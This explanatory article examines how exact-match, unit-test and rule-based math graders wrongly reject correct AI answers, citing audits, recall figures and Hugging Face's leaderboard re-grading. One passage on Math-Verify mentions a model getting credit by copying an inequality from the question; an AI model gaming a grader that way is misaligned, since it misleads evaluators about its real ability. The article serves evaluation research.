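# Exact-match and unit-test graders that reject correct answers

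## What an automatic grader checks and how it can reject a correct answer

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring responses. The grader, which many papers call a "verifier", is the program, model or person that uses this rule to decide whether a response counts as correct. In mathematics and programming, the grader is often a short program, and it sometimes marks a correct response wrong because its designers did not account for the form of the response.

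If the stored answer to a question is 1/2 and a language model answers 0.5, a grader that compares the two as strings of characters will reject the model's answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) introduces its survey of grader errors with this example. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports the same error on a real benchmark question, which asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure when each has a one-in-five chance. The stored answer is 448/15625, and a rule-based grader rejected a model's answer of 0.028672, which is exactly the same number.

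Unit tests can reject correct code because it lacks a function with a particular name. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, can also draw diagrams of a program's classes. A user reported that the diagrams ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the accompanying tests import it by name, but the user's report never mentions that name. A model that works from the report alone can fix the diagrams with a function called something else, or with no new function at all. The test file then stops with an error at its import line, before it has checked any diagrams.

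People use benchmark scores to measure what AI systems can do, but rejecting correct answers lowers a system's score without changing its ability. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company bases its deployment and safety decisions partly on such scores. The error is most worrying when someone cites a low score as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

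### What exact match and unit tests compare

If thirty systems each attempt 500 programming tasks, they produce 15,000 pieces of code, and without an automatic grader someone who knows the projects would have to read every one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to building evaluations, describes human graders as expensive, slow and often required to be experts. It describes code-based graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, so two laboratories that run the same check on the same response should get the same result. According to the guide, their main weakness is that they are brittle when a valid response departs from the expected pattern.

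Exact match, the simplest check, accepts a response only if its text equals a stored reference answer, usually after some clean-up of both texts (normalization). *SQuAD* (2016), a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, stores several human answers per question and accepts a response that matches any of them once punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" are removed. *SQuAD* also graded people this way, treating one person's answer to each question as the response and the other people's answers as the references. The people scored only 77.0%. Most mismatches came from inessential words rather than disagreements about substance, as when one person wrote "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough".

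Comparing text works even less well for computer programs, because two programs can do the same thing and share hardly a line. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave this as one reason for grading code by running it, and added that human developers judge code the same way. They found that incorrect programs often resembled the reference solution more closely, on a standard measure of text similarity, than correct ones did. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 small Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result, and a solution counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem.

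Unit tests allow any algorithm and any order of steps, provided the results agree. But each test still ends in a comparison, often an exact match on the program's output. *DS-1000* (2022), a benchmark of data-science problems, points to tasks such as drawing 100 random samples from a distribution, where even the reference solution gives different output each time it runs. An exact match can also reject correct code that involves no randomness. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, describe a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, in which a date field crashes if someone submits an enormous year. The issue is a request to stop the crash, but the test passes only if the repaired code returns the string "0-0-0". A programmer could reasonably return the submitted values instead, as the field already does for other invalid dates, but that repair would fail the test.

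SWE-bench Verified is stricter still, because a response must pass every test. The tests, which the model isn't shown, are those that failed before the human fix and passed after it, plus older ones that check whether the response broke other parts of the project.

### The four possible outcomes

A response is either correct or wrong, and the grader either accepts or rejects it. The table sorts 100 invented responses by both.

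| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response | 48 | 12 (false rejections) | 60 |
| Wrong response | 2 (false acceptances) | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A false rejection is a correct response marked wrong, and a false acceptance is a wrong response marked correct. Many papers call these false negatives and false positives.

Recall is the share of correct responses that the grader accepts, here 48 out of 60 (80%). The false-rejection rate is one minus recall, or 12 out of 60 (20%). Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, 48 out of 50 (96%). The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts, 2 out of 40 (5%). The benchmark score would be 50%, although 60% of the responses were correct.

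A grader can have high precision but low recall. If the answer to a question is one half, a grader that accepts only the string "1/2" will never accept a wrong answer, so its precision is perfect, but it will reject every correct response written as 0.5. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that widely used mathematics graders had near-perfect precision but an average recall of 86%, so they rejected an average of 14% of correct responses.

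Published percentages of false rejections need care because researchers divide by different totals. The 12 false rejections in the table are 12% of all responses, 20% of the correct ones and 24% of the rejected ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* reports a rate of 10.4% for a rule-based grader, which means 52 false rejections among 500 responses, both correct and incorrect. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of the responses a grader had rejected were correct. Calculating a grader's recall from either percentage also requires the number of correct responses.

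Getting that number takes extra work. The grader's verdict determines which column of the table a response belongs in, but placing it in a row requires a separate judgement of whether it was really correct, from human reviewers or another grader that people have reason to trust more. A benchmark score of 50% normally comes without this second judgement, so it gives only the column totals.

The natural standard for the second reading is the task as the model received it. *Relic* (2026), a paper on groups of cooperating AI agents, distinguishes unseen test cases from unseen requirements. If the instructions call for a program that handles every valid file in a certain format, a valid file the model has never seen is a fair test. If they call for an error log, a grader that accepts only one wording, which the instructions don't give, has added a requirement. Failing a response because it lacks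 that wording is a false rejection, since the response did what the instructions asked.

### One stored solution, many acceptable ones

All these cases arise because a task has a set of acceptable solutions, while the grader has only one of them or a few checks derived from it. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) points out that a software project's history records one solution to each problem, though the problem may have many.

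Let A be the set of responses that satisfy the task and G the set that the grader accepts. False rejections are the responses in A but outside G, and false acceptances are those in G but outside A. For the question about one half, A contains 1/2, 0.5, 50%, 2/4 and infinitely many other expressions, while under strict exact match G contains only one. The wording of the question can shrink A. If the question requires a fraction in lowest terms, 2/4 is wrong and the grader is right to reject it.

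With code, nobody can write out A, and G depends on tests that were usually written for another purpose. Aggarwal and Hu observe that most tests in SWE-bench-style benchmarks were written to confirm that one particular fix works. This made sense for the original programmers, who wanted to protect the code they were about to adopt and had no reason to allow for a different fix by someone who had never seen theirs. It becomes a problem when a benchmark uses these tests as a general standard of correctness.

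Adding tests can reduce false acceptance, but it can also increase false rejection. Each new test can only shrink G, because it gives programs one more way to fail. This is often an improvement. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports that almost all scores on HumanEval fell under a larger set of tests, because the few original tests had accepted wrong programs. But a test that checks a detail the task left open also removes correct programs from G. A set of tests can be both too loose and too strict, for instance if it checks an error message word for word but never tries an empty input.

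False rejections are also harder to detect than false acceptances. One wrong program that passes shows that the tests are too weak, but as Aggarwal and Hu point out, a program that fails may be either wrong or correct and rejected. To find out which, someone has to judge it against instructions in ordinary language. False rejections can therefore go unnoticed in a benchmark for years, with the affected questions appearing to be hard.

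### Three faults that lower a score in the same way

A correct response can also fail because the reference answer is wrong or the test environment breaks. These failures appear in the same cell of the table as rejected valid alternatives, but they have different causes and need different repairs.

A grader can reject a correct answer because the reference answer is wrong, even when the comparison works perfectly. If the answer key lists 12 but the true answer is 14, the grader rejects 14 because it differs from 12. A more tolerant comparison would not help. The wrong key also produces false acceptances, because a model that gives the same wrong answer gets full credit. Gupta and Joshi distinguish these errors from checker errors and report that they affect 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions. Fixing them requires solving the problem again and correcting the key.

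A broken environment can make a fair test reject a correct response. OpenAI lists the wrong operating system and the wrong version of Python as causes of such failures in the original SWE-bench, and a shortage of memory can also cause them. Evaluators deal with this by checking tasks on their own machines before counting them. Epoch AI, for example, runs only the 484 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure.

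Even when the reference is right and the environment works, a grader can reject a valid alternative solution. The usual safety check misses this fault. Anthropic recommends keeping a reference solution for every task and confirming that it passes all the graders, which shows that the task is solvable and the graders are set up properly. This check has a good chance of exposing a broken environment, but it can't expose a test that is too strict, because the reference solution has the function name or returns the string that the test looks for. Exposing that fault requires a correct solution that differs from the reference.

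A single benchmark can have several of these faults. When Claude Opus 4.5 scored poorly on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce the results of published research, a researcher at Anthropic reviewed the grading by hand. The stored value for one answer was 96.124991…, and the grader had penalised 96.12. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions, and some involved randomness that made the stored result impossible to reproduce exactly.

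## How math graders reject equivalent answers

Most math benchmark questions have a single correct value, but the grader has to accept it in any equivalent form. Suppose a question asks for the probability that two dice add up to a multiple of three. Twelve of the 36 outcomes do, so a model answers 12/36, while the reference answer is 1/3. A grader that doesn't treat the two fractions as equal will reject the correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* uses this pair of fractions to illustrate false rejection.

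A rule-based math grader usually finds the final answer in the response, then cleans up the text, parses it into a mathematical object that a program can calculate with, and finally compares the result with the reference answer. Math-Verify, an open-source grader from Hugging Face, works this way, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. An error at any of these steps can make the grader reject a correct answer.

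### Finding the answer

Models often write a page or more of reasoning, so the grader first has to find the final answer. Prompts commonly ask for it inside `\boxed{}`, a command in LaTeX, the typesetting language that models normally use for formulas. The dice answer would then be `\boxed{\frac{12}{36}}`. A grader that searches only for a box will find no answer in "the probability is 12/36". ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, for example, simplifies the official grader for Qwen2.5-Math, a family of math models, and keeps the parsing for only one boxed format.

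A grader can also reject an answer, even a boxed one, because it isn't in the required wording. Hugging Face used to run the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. According to its article *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the leaderboard's old grader required the exact sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The grader found no answer in "So it's 1/9" or in a response that ended with a boxed 5.

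Math-Verify is more flexible. It tries search patterns from the most specific format to the most general, gives priority to the last match in the response, and keeps the first candidate it can parse. But its LaTeX search needs markers such as dollar signs around a formula, so it extracts nothing from a bare `x = 1`.

### Cleaning and parsing

Cleaning removes differences that have no mathematical meaning. Math-Verify repairs some broken LaTeX and deletes font commands and units, so "10 cm" becomes 10. The programmers must anticipate each difference, and they can miss ordinary ones. Xin (2026) found in *Where the Verifier Fails* that Math-Verify accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction with a full stop or a line break after it.

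Many graders parse answers with SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The leaderboard's old grader couldn't parse intervals, matrices or "100%". It also parsed the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as just 0, which is worse than failing to parse it, because the grader then compared the wrong expression.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, found a similar fault when they chose a grader for training their models. They checked five rule-based graders by hand on a small set of problems and dropped the Qwen2.5 grader, which tended to lose information such as the exponent in a², and the PRIME grader, which sometimes stalled. A correct answer of a² fails if the exponent disappears from only one side of the comparison, and a wrong answer of a is marked correct if it disappears from both.

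He et al. found that parsing the reference answer directly could also alter the expression, so they put a box around it first. They called this step crucial, although it doesn't change the mathematics.

The dice answer passes these steps if it is boxed and the parser supports fractions. The grader extracts `\frac{12}{36}`, which needs no cleaning, and converts it to a number.

### Comparing text, numbers and symbols

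The simplest comparison, between two strings, rejects the dice answer because `\frac{12}{36}` and `\frac{1}{3}` are different text. Huang and colleagues describe the grader in VERL, a toolkit for training models, as mainly string matching, while the Qwen and Hugging Face graders also interpret the LaTeX.

If the strings differ, a more thorough grader compares the answers as numbers. 12/36 and 1/3 both equal 0.3333…, so 12/36 passes. Graders usually allow a small difference, called a tolerance, because models round their answers. The leaderboard's old grader had no tolerance and rejected 0.333333 when the correct answer was 1/3.

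Answers with variables need a symbolic comparison. The grader subtracts one expression from the other and checks whether the difference simplifies to zero. This shows that (1 − p²)/3 equals (−p² + 1)/3, but only if the grader parses both expressions correctly. Huang and colleagues describe a question about intersecting diagonals in a polygon with n sides. The reference answer was C with a subscript n and a superscript 4, a notation for the number of ways to choose four things from n. The model wrote out the formula, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, and the grader rejected it.

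Graders need separate rules for sets and lists, because the order of the elements often doesn't matter. The old leaderboard grader couldn't match the union of {1} and {1, 4} to {1, 4}. Math-Verify compares finite sets element by element.

Some equivalent answers pass every earlier step but are still rejected because the grader lacks context from the question. Huang and colleagues mention "3 hours" against "180 minutes", and 0.5π against 90°. A grader that deletes units compares 3 with 180 and rejects the answer. It would also wrongly accept "3 minutes" for "3 hours". The angles are equal if 0.5π is in radians, which a person would know from the question. Math-Verify's comparison function receives the reference answer and the response but not the question, so it can't use this information.

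### Seven classes of false rejection

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, sorted such failures by what differs between the two answers. They had a language model answer each of more than 250,000 math problems four times. They gave two other language models the responses that the PRIME grader had rejected, and counted a response as a false rejection only if both judged it correct. A manual check of 200 of these cases found one mistake. Their taxonomy has seven classes and 31 subtypes. The table gives one of their examples for each class and the step at which a better grader could have recognised the match.

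| Class | Reference answer | Equivalent response | Step that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting and syntax | f(x) = 2 x | f(x)=2x | Cleaning |
| Mathematical notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | Parsing and comparison |
| Equivalent expressions | 2 to the power −2/3 | 1 over the cube root of 4 | Symbolic comparison |
| Numerical representation | 10³ | 1000 | Numeric comparison |
| Language and context | 16, 3, 1, 1 | w=16, d=3, a=1, b=1 | Cleaning and parsing |
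| Sets and lists | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) | Comparison of sets |
| Symbols | … + πk | … + nπ | Comparison that allows renaming |

A programmer could handle most rows by writing a specific rule for each. The language class is harder to cover with rules. For example, one reference answer is "Any odd number of participants", and the response is "odd". No algebra library can match those two phrases, and a rule for them would help with hardly any other question. Language differences were also the most common cause of false rejection in Xu and colleagues' data, followed by formatting and then notation.

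A few of the examples are not strictly equivalent. The taxonomy pairs the response 85.71 with the reference answer 600/7, which is 85.714285…, and the response 1.3% with the reference answer 1.27%. Whether a grader should accept these depends on how precise an answer the question asked for. The two judging models had the question, so they could take this into account, but a reader who has only the pairs can't check their decisions.

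### Xin's audit of four graders

Xin's audit takes a reference answer and rewrites it in a way that can't change its meaning, for instance by adding a line break or replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`, which only affects the size of the printed fraction. The two versions are equivalent by construction, so any rejection by the grader must be false. This means nobody has to judge separately which responses are correct. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. Researchers normally use it to test models, by altering the question.

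The audit was a response to a Hugging Face guide, which reported that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of reference answers when it compared each one with itself, and attributed the failures to LaTeX parsing. Xin wanted to know which forms of answer caused the failures and whether other graders failed at the same rate.

Xin used 4,990 reference answers, 2,990 from existing collections of math problems and 2,000 that Xin generated, mainly because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the collected answers. The audit applied 43 transformations and gathered 307,420 verdicts from four graders. Two were settings of Math-Verify, one that extracts LaTeX and one that extracts only plain expressions such as 1/2. The third, a string normalizer derived from the DeepSeek-Math project, cleans up two texts and compares them. The fourth, a cascade, tries an exact text match, then a numeric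 comparison and then a symbolic one.

| Grader | Pairs scored | Accepted | Returned a verdict | Accepted when it returned a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

All the pairs in this table are equivalent, so a perfect grader would accept 100% of them. The graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2%, so the old 94% figure describes one grader and doesn't apply to math graders in general.

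Xin presents this as a spread on identical inputs, but the number of pairs differs between graders because the audit scores each grader only on the forms it is meant to handle. This is reasonable for finding bugs, but it raises the string normalizer's score, because its rejections of every set and every unreduced fraction were not counted. If all 31,266 pairs counted for every grader, Xin's figures imply that the string normalizer would accept about 87%, the same as the cascade, and the plain setting of Math-Verify about 42%.

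The verdict on the dice answer depends on the grader. The audit included 2,062 unreduced fractions like 12/36. Math-Verify's LaTeX setting accepted all of them, the string normalizer and the plain setting rejected all of them, and the cascade returned no verdict on any of them.

The Math-Verify library's two settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the 31,266 pairs. Those pairs include 8,313 in forms that the plain setting isn't meant to read. Two of those forms account for more than a third of the disagreements, because the LaTeX setting accepted them and the plain setting rejected nearly all of them. Math-Verify's documentation recommends the plain setting for reference answers that are simple numbers. The disagreement still matters because papers that report a benchmark score rarely say which setting they used. Xin recommends that they name the grader, its version and its extraction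 settings.

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the LaTeX setting and 74.1% in the plain one. Xin concludes that the problem is mostly careless text handling, which is easy to fix, rather than difficult mathematical grammar. But about half of the scored pairs tested whitespace or punctuation, so this category was likely to produce the most failures. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of those pairs and 37.5% of the pairs with sets. Sets account for only 3.8% of its failures because the audit had 634 pairs with sets, compared with 15,704 for whitespace and punctuation.

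Real responses also produce a different mix of grading errors. Language differences were the most common type in Xu and colleagues' data, but Xin's rewrites contain little ordinary language. A developer who made a grader handle every full stop and line break correctly would therefore remove most of the failures in Xin's audit, but possibly far fewer on an actual benchmark.

It is also unclear how often Math-Verify users would run into the full-stop problem. Xin calls LaTeX extraction the library's default, while the documentation on Ecosyste.ms describes the default as a combination of LaTeX and plain extraction, and recommends that combination for model responses. The documentation also lists spaces and dots among what the cleaning step repairs. The rejections may therefore come from the extraction step, and a different setting might avoid some of them. The library may also have changed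 between versions.

Xin's paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, but the code and all the verdicts are public, so others can check them. The synthetic answers affect the results more than the paper suggests. Without them, the cascade accepts 88.3%, the string normalizer 87.8%, the LaTeX setting 84.1% and the plain setting 57.5%. The top two graders swap places, although Xin writes that the order stays the same, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates shrinks from about 41 points to 31.

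We also can't infer from the audit how many points a model loses on a benchmark because, as Xin acknowledges, real models don't produce all these rewrites equally often. A model that never ends its boxed answer with a full stop loses nothing when a grader mishandles full stops. Xin nevertheless describes the measured rates as a lower bound on the rates for real responses. This doesn't follow, because the real rates could be higher or lower depending on what the model tends to write.

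### Rejections and missing verdicts

A grader that crashes, times out or can't parse an answer hasn't judged it, and Xin counts these cases separately from rejections. The cascade accepted every pair it judged, and all its 3,967 failures came from parsing errors. The string normalizer always returned a verdict, and all its failures were rejections.

If the benchmark treats a missing verdict as a wrong answer, the model loses the same credit in both cases, but the fixes are different. The cascade needs a parser that handles sets and unreduced fractions, and its comparison rules may be fine. The string normalizer needs better rules for deciding when two answers match.

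Missing verdicts can also make a grader look stricter than it is. If a grader crashes on every wrong answer in a test, a careless count would give it a false-acceptance rate of zero, even though it rejected none of them. Xin therefore calculates error rates for each category from the verdicts the grader returned, and gives no rate when it returned none.

### How a tolerance accepts wrong answers

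The numeric tolerance that accepts 0.333333 can also accept wrong answers. The cascade uses a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, so it accepts a response that differs from the reference answer by at most one ten-thousandth of that answer's size. If the reference answer is 10,000, the permitted difference is 1, so 10,001 passes.

To test this, Xin gave the graders answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected all of them when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more, so its average false-acceptance rate of 16.0% is misleading. The other three graders rejected every off-by-one answer. Xin doesn't trace the cascade to a particular published library, so the result applies to graders with a similar tolerance, not to math graders in general.

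Other math graders use much tighter limits. HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, the documentation for one of them, gives a default relative tolerance of 10⁻⁹ and a looser 10⁻³ for percentages. At 10⁻⁹, an off-by-one error passes only when the answers are about a billion or larger. But 0.333333 differs from 1/3 by about one part in a million, so it would fail the numeric comparison.

No single relative tolerance gets all these cases right. The response 85.71 differs from 600/7 by about 0.005%, while a count of 100,001 differs from the correct 100,000 by only 0.001%. Any tolerance loose enough to accept the rounded fraction will also accept the miscount. A person would accept the first and reject the second because a count has to be exact and a decimal is often rounded, but a tolerance check uses only the size of the difference.

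### When a rejection is fair

A grader that compares numbers would accept 12/36 even if the dice question had asked for lowest terms. Similarly, if a question asked a model to factor x² − 1, a grader that compares expressions symbolically would accept x² − 1 itself, because its difference from (x − 1)(x + 1) simplifies to zero. Making a grader more tolerant of form can therefore make it accept wrong answers when the form is part of the task.

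Math-Verify accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference answer is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but rejects the inequality when the reference answer is the interval. According to its documentation, this is deliberate, because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise get credit for copying it from the question. Users can turn the rule off.

The rule also rejects correct answers from models that solved the problem. In the taxonomy of Xu and colleagues, the response k < −5 to the reference answer (−∞, −5) is a standard example of a false rejection, but Math-Verify's default rule would reject it by design. If the model had to solve a longer inequality to get k < −5, rejecting it is a mistake. The grader can't distinguish solving from copying because it doesn't receive the question.

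Math-Verify's documentation recommends stricter settings when the grader's result is used as a training reward, because developers want the model to learn to write valid LaTeX. With these settings the grader no longer repairs malformed commands, so a response that passes in an evaluation could fail in training. The stricter settings make sense for training, but the more forgiving ones are better for testing whether the model can do the mathematics.

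The old leaderboard's required sentence is a harder case. In the forum thread *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the user SandInTheDunes asked about an unexpectedly low math score, and the leaderboard's staff replied that the model hadn't followed the format of the examples in the prompt. The prompt did include five worked examples that ended with the required sentence, so leaving it out is a real shortcoming in a model that is supposed to follow examples. But the leaderboard presented the result as a math score, and Hugging Face later accepted that marking such answers wrong is a problem if the aim is to measure how good a model is at math.

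## How many correct math answers are rejected, and from which models

Huang and colleagues report that common rule-based graders reject between 5% and 22% of the correct answers a strong open model writes to math problems. The rate varies with the grader and the problems, and it reaches 65% on general science questions. These figures come from real model outputs, unlike Xin's, which came from rewritten reference answers. Using real outputs requires a way to determine which ones are correct, and each study used a different method.

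### Recall on math and general science

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four collections used to train math models. Four open models, two that reason briefly and two that reason at length, produced 2,000 responses per collection, or 8,000 in total. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged each response. It received the question, the reference answer and the model's final answer, with instructions to compare the two answers without solving the problem itself.

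"Correct" here means equivalent to the reference answer, even if that answer is wrong. Two people also labelled 1,000 responses, including 200 from a fifth collection on general science. Their agreement with GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The table gives the recall of three graders on responses from the largest reasoning model in the study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

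| Problems | VERL | Qwen | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepScaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| Average of these four | 86% | 92% | 93% |
| General science | 35% | 58% | 47% |

Precision was about 99% or higher on all four math collections.

The paper's headline figure, an average recall of 86%, matches only the VERL column. The 78% on Skywork-OR1 is also from VERL. The other two graders reject about half as many correct answers as VERL's string matching. On similar problems, Math-Verify would probably reject about 7% of correct answers, rather than 14%.

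Mistakes by the judge, GPT-4o, matter more for graders with lower false-rejection rates. If GPT-4o wrongly marks one response in a hundred as correct, and the grader rightly rejects it, the study wrongly counts that as a false rejection. This would hardly change a rate of 22%, but it could account for a fair part of a 5% rate.

The general science questions come from WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics, chemistry and finance. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports an even lower recall. A grader based on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. In one of the paper's examples, the reference answer is 4.9 J and the response is 4.9 N·m, which is the same amount of work. In another, the reference lists two pressures, "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr", and the response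 gives them in a full sentence. Lists and phrases caused the most rejections, but the grader also rejected some multiple-choice answers because the model wrote out the text of an option instead of its letter.

The 22.2% and the 47% in the table both describe Math-Verify on questions of this kind. The studies used different answering models and different judges, which could explain the gap. The 47% is better supported because its judge, GPT-4o, graded answers from other models, and its agreement with people on the science questions was 0.91. For the 22.2%, Ma and colleagues used Gemini both to write candidate answers and to judge them, so it may have judged its own answers too leniently. The 22.2% also isn't a rate for math benchmarks, since the collection covers many subjects and leaves out math questions below university level.

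### Two percentages with different denominators

Xu and colleagues found that 87,000 of the 226,000 responses that the PRIME grader had rejected (38.5%) were correct. Their abstract wrongly gives this figure as a share of all the model's responses. A diagram in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* wrongly presents it as a false-negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that the grader rejects, although that paper's text describes it correctly.

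The grader probably rejected close to 10% of correct responses. Four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems make about a million responses. The grader rejected 226,000 of them, which leaves about 774,000. If it correctly accepted nearly all of those, adding the 87,000 it wrongly rejected gives about 861,000 correct responses, and 87,000 is 10% of that. The real rate is somewhat higher because the study left out responses with no boxed answer. If there were 100,000 of those, the rate would be 11%.

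The two percentages can differ much more than this. Let c be the share of responses that are correct and f the share of correct responses that the grader rejects. If the grader never accepts a wrong answer, correct responses make up fc / (fc + 1 − c) of its rejections. The table applies this formula to a hypothetical grader that rejects 10% of each model's correct responses, with 1,000 responses from each of four models.

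| Correct responses | False rejections | Wrong responses | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 95 | 50 | 66% |
| 800 | 80 | 200 | 29% |
| 500 | 50 | 500 | 9% |
| 200 | 20 | 800 | 2% |

The grader is equally strict with all four models, but the last column ranges from 2% to 66%. A strong model makes few real mistakes, so correct answers make up a larger share of what the grader rejects. This share will therefore rise as models improve, even if the grader's recall stays the same.

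In the training experiments of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, a small judging model re-examined a random sample of the responses that a rule-based grader had rejected. It overturned 23% of the rejections in one run and 27% in another. These figures are lower than Xu and colleagues', but the answering model was also much smaller than theirs, so it may simply have made more real mistakes.

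The same paper's 52 false rejections in 500 responses also allow a rough estimate of the share of correct answers rejected. The responses were Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, and the grader made no false acceptances. Elsewhere in the paper, this model averages 52.0% on MATH-500, or about 260 problems. If those 260 are the answers the grader accepted, 312 were correct and the grader rejected 17% of them. If the 260 already include the 52, it rejected 20% of the correct answers. Both figures are uncertain because the two results may come from different graders, and the researchers don't explain how they decided that the 52 answers were correct.

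A language model judging the same 500 problems made 81 false rejections and 168 false acceptances. In one case, it accepted an empty box as the answer to 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which equals −50. A model's verdicts are not reliable by default, so a study that uses them as its standard of truth needs a human to check them.

Xu and colleagues did check theirs, but only on responses that both judging models had marked correct. The check found one mistake in 200 but couldn't show how many correct answers the judges had missed, so the 87,000 is more likely too low than too high.

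### Hugging Face's re-grading of 3,751 models

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the old math grader on its Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify and re-graded all 3,751 submitted models. The test had 1,324 problems from the hardest level of the MATH collection. On average, models got credit for 61 more problems, which raised their scores by 4.66 percentage points.

Model families differed widely from the average. Scores for Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled, and scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled. DeepSeek's models usually put their answers in a box, and the old grader couldn't extract them from it. Hugging Face first noticed the problem because Qwen's scores were far below the ones its developers reported.

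These ratios roughly indicate the old grader's recall. If a family's score doubles, the old grader had accepted only half of the answers that Math-Verify accepts. Assuming Math-Verify's verdicts are right, the old grader rejected more than half of the Qwen models' correct answers and nearly two thirds of DeepSeek's. Hugging Face had no independent check on which answers were correct, so the gains don't include any correct answers that both graders rejected.

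The new grader also changed the rankings. Nvidia's AceMath models took the top places in math, with models derived from Qwen just below them. On the overall leaderboard, which combined several tests, the top four places stayed the same, but many other models rose by 200 places or more.

### Why recall might fall as models get stronger

Huang and colleagues report that Math-Verify's recall fell as the answering models got stronger. Recall averaged 92% on the two models that reason at length, which they call "much lower" than on the weaker models. If this continues, benchmark scores will understate the ability of the best models most, and the error will grow as models improve.

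The drop between the two groups is at most about eight points, though, because recall can't exceed 100%. The evidence also comes from only four models, and it doesn't show recall falling steadily as models get stronger. Math-Verify's recall was 93% on the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. If the 92% is a plain average of the two reasoning models, its recall on the 7-billion-parameter one was about 91%. The two groups are models that reason at length and models that don't, and they differ in training as well as strength.

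Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to harder questions. They argue that only the stronger models solve the complex problems, and that rule-based graders misjudge the answers to them.

A grader could reject a larger share of a stronger model's correct answers even if every model wrote its answers in the same way. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions with plain numbers as answers and 20 hard ones with complicated formulas, and the grader accepts 98% of correct answers to the easy questions and 70% of correct answers to the hard ones. If a weak model solves 60 easy questions and 2 hard ones, the grader would accept 97% of its correct answers. If a strong model solves 78 easy questions and 16 hard ones, the grader would accept 93%. The strong model's rate is lower only because a larger share of its correct answers are formulas.

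The results for the four math collections fit this explanation. All three graders had their lowest recall on Skywork-OR1, which Huang and colleagues call challenging, and the answering model was the same throughout. But the collections also differ in the kinds of answer they ask for, and the science results suggest that this matters more. Recall on the science questions was 35% to 58%, yet the study doesn't show that they are harder than competition math, and 4.9 N·m, for example, is the answer to a simple physics exercise.

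Difficulty is also hard to separate from grading, because researchers often measure a problem's difficulty by how many responses a grader accepts. Xu and colleagues trained a model on problems with low pass rates. At one early stage, the PRIME grader accepted no responses to 50% of these problems, while the judging models accepted none to 35%. The remaining 15% had correct responses, but PRIME rejected all of them. Choosing difficult problems by pass rate will therefore include many that were selected because their answers are hard to grade.

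Longer answers are another possible cause. Huang and colleagues write that graders fail especially when the final answer is long, but they don't break down recall by answer length. Short answers can fail too, as 4.9 N·m did. The length of the reasoning shouldn't matter much, because these graders compare only the final answer, though they may have more trouble finding it in a long response.

The leaderboard re-grading is the best evidence that graders reject correct answers because of unfamiliar formats. Every model faced the same problems, so harder questions can't explain why DeepSeek's scores tripled while the average model gained under five points. DeepSeek gained so much mainly because the original grader couldn't read its boxed answers. That grader was unusually crude, however, and all three graders in the recall table can read a boxed answer.

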